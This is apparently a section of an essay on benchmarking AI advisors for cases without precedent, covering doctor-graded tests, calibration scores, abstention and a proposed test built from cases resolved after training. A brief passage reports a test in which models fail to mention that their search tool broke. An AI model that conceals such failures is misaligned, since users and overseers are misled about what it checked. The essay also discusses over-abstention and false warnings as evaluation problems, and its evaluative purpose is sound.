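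Those two models get their scores in different ways. Claude answers 68% of the questions correctly and, if the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, gets about 22% wrong. Gemini gives a wrong answer to only 11% of the questions it doesn't get right, which works out at about 59% right and 5% wrong. A user with an unfamiliar problem might prefer Gemini because it gives fewer wrong answers. But every question in this test has a recorded answer, so a model only has to recognize when it doesn't know the answer, without working out whether anyone else does.

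### Grading by doctors

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, replaces the answer key with criteria written by doctors. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 doctors from 60 countries helped to develop its 5,000 health conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and the score for a reply is

points for all the criteria it meets / total of the positive points available

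with negative results counted as 0. One of the seven themes is responding under uncertainty. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give an example in which a user demands the cause of a headache and refuses to provide any more information. A reply earns 5 points for suitable hedging and 5 for answering the query and recommending professional advice. Their own company's product got all 10 by declining to diagnose, listing common causes and suggesting "a healthcare professional". That may be enough for a headache, but a reply to the woman could meet the same two criteria without telling her which specialist to see or what to ask.

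OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scores 58.3 out of 100 on HealthBench and 36.6 on the benchmark's 1,000 hardest conversations. Both scores are corrected for length, because longer replies can meet more criteria. Without the correction, Astra's overall score is 56.9, lower than the 59.8 that OpenAI had reported for o3, a much older model. OpenAI now thinks HealthBench is close to the point where differences between the best models are mostly noise, and recommends a newer test for clinicians' questions, on which Astra scores 64.7. All these scores average many kinds of conversation, so they can hide poor answers to uncertain cases, just as good average calibration can hide overconfidence on unfamiliar questions.

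Doctors' judgments are still a promising way to grade replies when nobody knows the outcome. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, examined 29,511 decisions about whether a reply met a criterion, most of them made by two doctors. The doctors disagreed on 22.5% overall. For a subset, other doctors had labelled the kind of uncertainty in the conversation:

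| Uncertainty in the conversation | Decisions on which doctors disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Medicine has no clear answer | 13.4% |
| Missing details or unclear wording | 28.0% |

When the conversation contained the relevant details, doctors agreed about as often on replies to medically uncertain questions as on replies to ordinary ones. Someone testing an advisor on unprecedented cases should give the graders a complete case file, even if the model sees only the user's short message. But two doctors who agree that a reply hedges properly can both be wrong about what will happen to the patient.

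Researchers can also compare the spread of a model's answers with the spread of doctors' opinions. *AcuityBench* (2026) does this for how urgently a patient needs care, pooling up to 15 answers per case from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The pooled answers matched the doctors' opinions better than any single model's did, but they still varied far less than the doctors' opinions and leaned towards more urgent care. If ten doctors split six to four over whether a patient can wait until tomorrow, a model that gives the same answer all 15 times doesn't show the user that doctors disagree.

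### Confidence, thresholds and rules

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, score a model's stated confidence by the decisions it would lead to. They start from the rule of Kalai and colleagues, in which a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points at threshold t. A user with threshold t accepts the answer if the model's stated confidence s is at least t. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a right answer earns s points, and a wrong one earns

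s + ln(1 − s)

which is negative. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected score is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s), which is highest when s = p. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the scores are:

| Stated confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.19 | 0.22 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.32 | 0.23 |
| 90% | 0.90 | −1.40 | −0.02 |
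| 99% | 0.99 | −3.62 | −0.85 |

Slight underconfidence barely lowers a model's score, while near-certainty in a wrong answer lowers it a lot. GPT-4o scored 0.70 on medical exam questions but −1.30 on short factual questions, most of which it got wrong. All 12 models scored below zero on the factual questions, worse than the zero they would have scored by always stating 0% confidence. Asking for three candidate answers with a probability for each raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from −2.97 to −0.25. Using known answers to adjust its confidence raised the score to 0.02, barely better than always stating 0% confidence. These models are older than the best current ones, but GPT-4o's results show that good calibration on exam questions may not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

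A high abstention rate can also mislead. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models with prompts that set how confident they had to be before answering. With the threshold at 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, so the models were responding to the wording rather than the threshold.

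Moon also trained one of the models to abstain according to the threshold. At a 75% threshold, it answered only 1% of the questions, but when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered more than 90%. The best commercial models may do better. Four that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose, although at 75% and 90% they scored worse than a model that never answers. Moon recommends reporting how often a model abstains, whether that rate changes with the threshold, and which questions the model answers.

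OpenAI also tests whether its models follow the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations covering 225 parts of the document. GPT-5 Thinking grades each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the reply passes if the median grade is 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89%, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

Guo and Wolfe acknowledge that the conversations are mostly "everyday, simple user scenarios". The test has fewer than three conversations per part of the Spec, so it can't measure any one behaviour precisely. If ten of the 596 conversations were about cases without precedent, a model could fail all ten and lose only 1.7 percentage points. The conversations also predate the October 2026 revision of the Spec.

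A narrower OpenAI test is closer to an advisor's situation. A model is given a task that requires a search while the search tool is broken, and the test checks whether its final reply mentions the failure. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol omitted this ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. An advisor that doesn't disclose a failed search could tell the woman that no similar patient exists when it was unable to check.

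### A proposal: use cases resolved after training

Evaluators can get around the lack of known correct answers by testing models on cases whose outcomes became known only after training ended. The design below is a proposal, although researchers already use parts of it. LiveCodeBench, for example, keeps collecting new programming problems so that models can't have memorised them.

1. Collect newly resolved cases, such as court rulings on questions of first impression, first reports of a drug in patients with two diseases, and newly fixed bugs.
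2. Have specialists search the records from before each outcome and drop any case with a comparable one.
3. Write the question as the user would have asked it at the time. The writer shouldn't know the outcome, because a published report naturally emphasises the details that proved important.
4. Match each case with a common one and a rare but recorded one, using the same length, tone and amount of detail.

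Here are some matches a researcher could look for:

| Resolved after training | Common match | Rare but recorded match |
|---|---|---|
| The first patient with Wilson disease and tuberous sclerosis to take everolimus | A patient with tuberous sclerosis and a healthy liver who takes everolimus | A patient with tuberous sclerosis and another rare disease, whose response to everolimus appears in one old case report |
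| The first ruling on whether a design file counts as goods | A mug from a shop breaks on first use | An injury from an unusual product that one earlier court has considered |
| A newly fixed fault in a driver on a new processor | A program that never closes its database connections | A fault with one report, in another project's bug tracker |

The matched cases prevent a model from passing by treating every strange-sounding question as unprecedented. The common case tests whether it can recognise an ordinary problem, and the rare but recorded case tests whether it can tell "rare" from "never recorded". Tahermazandarani and colleagues' experiment with "insufficient information" had no such comparison, because they changed the answer options but kept the same patients.

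If an advisor puts a patient's risk at 30% and the patient comes to harm, the estimate may still have been right, so researchers can judge such estimates only over many cases. Even with 100 cases and a true rate of 50%, chance alone would typically move the observed rate by about 5 points. The cases also aren't a random sample, since doctors publish surprising results and developers fix the bugs they can reproduce. The test would therefore be better for comparing models than for estimating how often they are right in daily use. In law, a prediction that the losing side would win may have been reasonable, so graders should mainly check whether the model set out both sides' arguments.

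The model might also find the outcome by searching. Switching off its search tool would prevent this, but then the test couldn't show whether the model searches properly and reports where it looked. It is better to let the model search a copy of the records that ends before the outcome was published. Web pages often change without a new date, so some pages in the copy may still reveal the outcome. Researchers should log the model's searches and discard any case in which it opened such a page.

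Testers should also ask the model, without search, how each case turned out, in case a later round of training included it. As another check, they could compare the model's scores on published and unpublished cases. Artificial Analysis does this with public and private questions, and across 86 models the average difference was only 0.2 points. Testers would still need to replace the cases regularly, because new models will learn from the same rulings and reports.

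### Six results to report separately

Suppose an advisor answers every question with "I found no comparable case. Please see a professional." It would recognise every unprecedented case and never invent an analogy, yet it would be useless. A single score could hide this, so researchers should report six results:

| Result | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Recognising that precedent is missing | The share of unprecedented cases in which the model tells the user it found no comparable case and names the features it compared |
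| False alarms | The share of common and of rare but recorded cases in which it wrongly gives the same warning |
| Invented comparisons | The share of replies with an earlier case that doesn't exist, turned out differently or isn't similar in what matters |
| Confidence | The Brier score or BAS once outcomes are known, reported separately for the three kinds of case |
| Usefulness | Specialists' ratings of whether the reply gives correct facts and a sensible next step, made without knowing the outcome or which model wrote it |
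| Referral | Whether the reply names the right kind of expert, the reason, what to bring and how soon to go |

Automatic grading can distort the false-alarm rate. Kirichenko and colleagues used a small model to decide whether each reply was an abstention, and it was right 88% of the time. Suppose a grader like this makes mistakes equally often in both directions, and an advisor gives false alarms on 5% of ordinary questions. The measured rate would be

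0.05 × 0.88 + 0.95 × 0.12 ≈ 16%

or about three times the real one. People should therefore check a sample of the grader's decisions, particularly on ordinary questions.

### When most warnings are false

Even a low false-alarm rate matters, because ordinary questions greatly outnumber unprecedented ones. Suppose that 2% of users' questions are unprecedented, and that an advisor flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest. (Nobody knows the real share.) Out of 1,000 questions:

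| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprecedented | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Other | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 flags are right, or about 15.5%. In the matched test, where a third of the cases are unprecedented, about 82% of the same advisor's flags would be right. Researchers should therefore recalculate the share of correct flags for the mix of questions users ask.

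Flagging all 20 unprecedented cases would raise the share of correct flags to only 17%, while reducing false alarms from 10% to 1% would raise it to 65%. Estimating a 1% false alarm rate to within half a percentage point with reasonable confidence takes about 1,500 ordinary questions, far more than the matched cases provide.

A person who asks this advisor ten questions a day would see the warning about once a day, and it would be false about five times out of six. Many users would probably learn to skip it, as Bo and colleagues feared with their fixed reminder, and would then miss it when it was right. If users took every warning seriously, then for every 18 people with good reason to see a specialist, 98 others might go without needing to.

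The warning still raises the chance that a case is unprecedented from 2% to 15.5%, while its absence lowers the chance to about 0.2%. A 15.5% chance can justify a minor precaution. For example, an early blood test is worth suggesting if its benefit in an unprecedented case is more than about 5.5 times its burden in an ordinary one. Stopping a medicine that works would need much stronger evidence.

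An advisor can also respond to a flag by checking again before it warns the user. Suppose a second search, with different terms and sources, confirms 95% of the correct flags and 20% of the false ones. About 17 correct warnings and 20 false ones would remain, so nearly half would be right. Even then, the advisor should say only that its searches found no comparable cases, not that the case is unprecedented.

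The right setting also depends on who uses the advisor. At a clinic for rare diseases, where perhaps 20% of questions have no precedent, the original advisor's flags would be right 69% of the time without a second search. A developer could reasonably show the warning prominently there, but require a second search before showing it to the general public.
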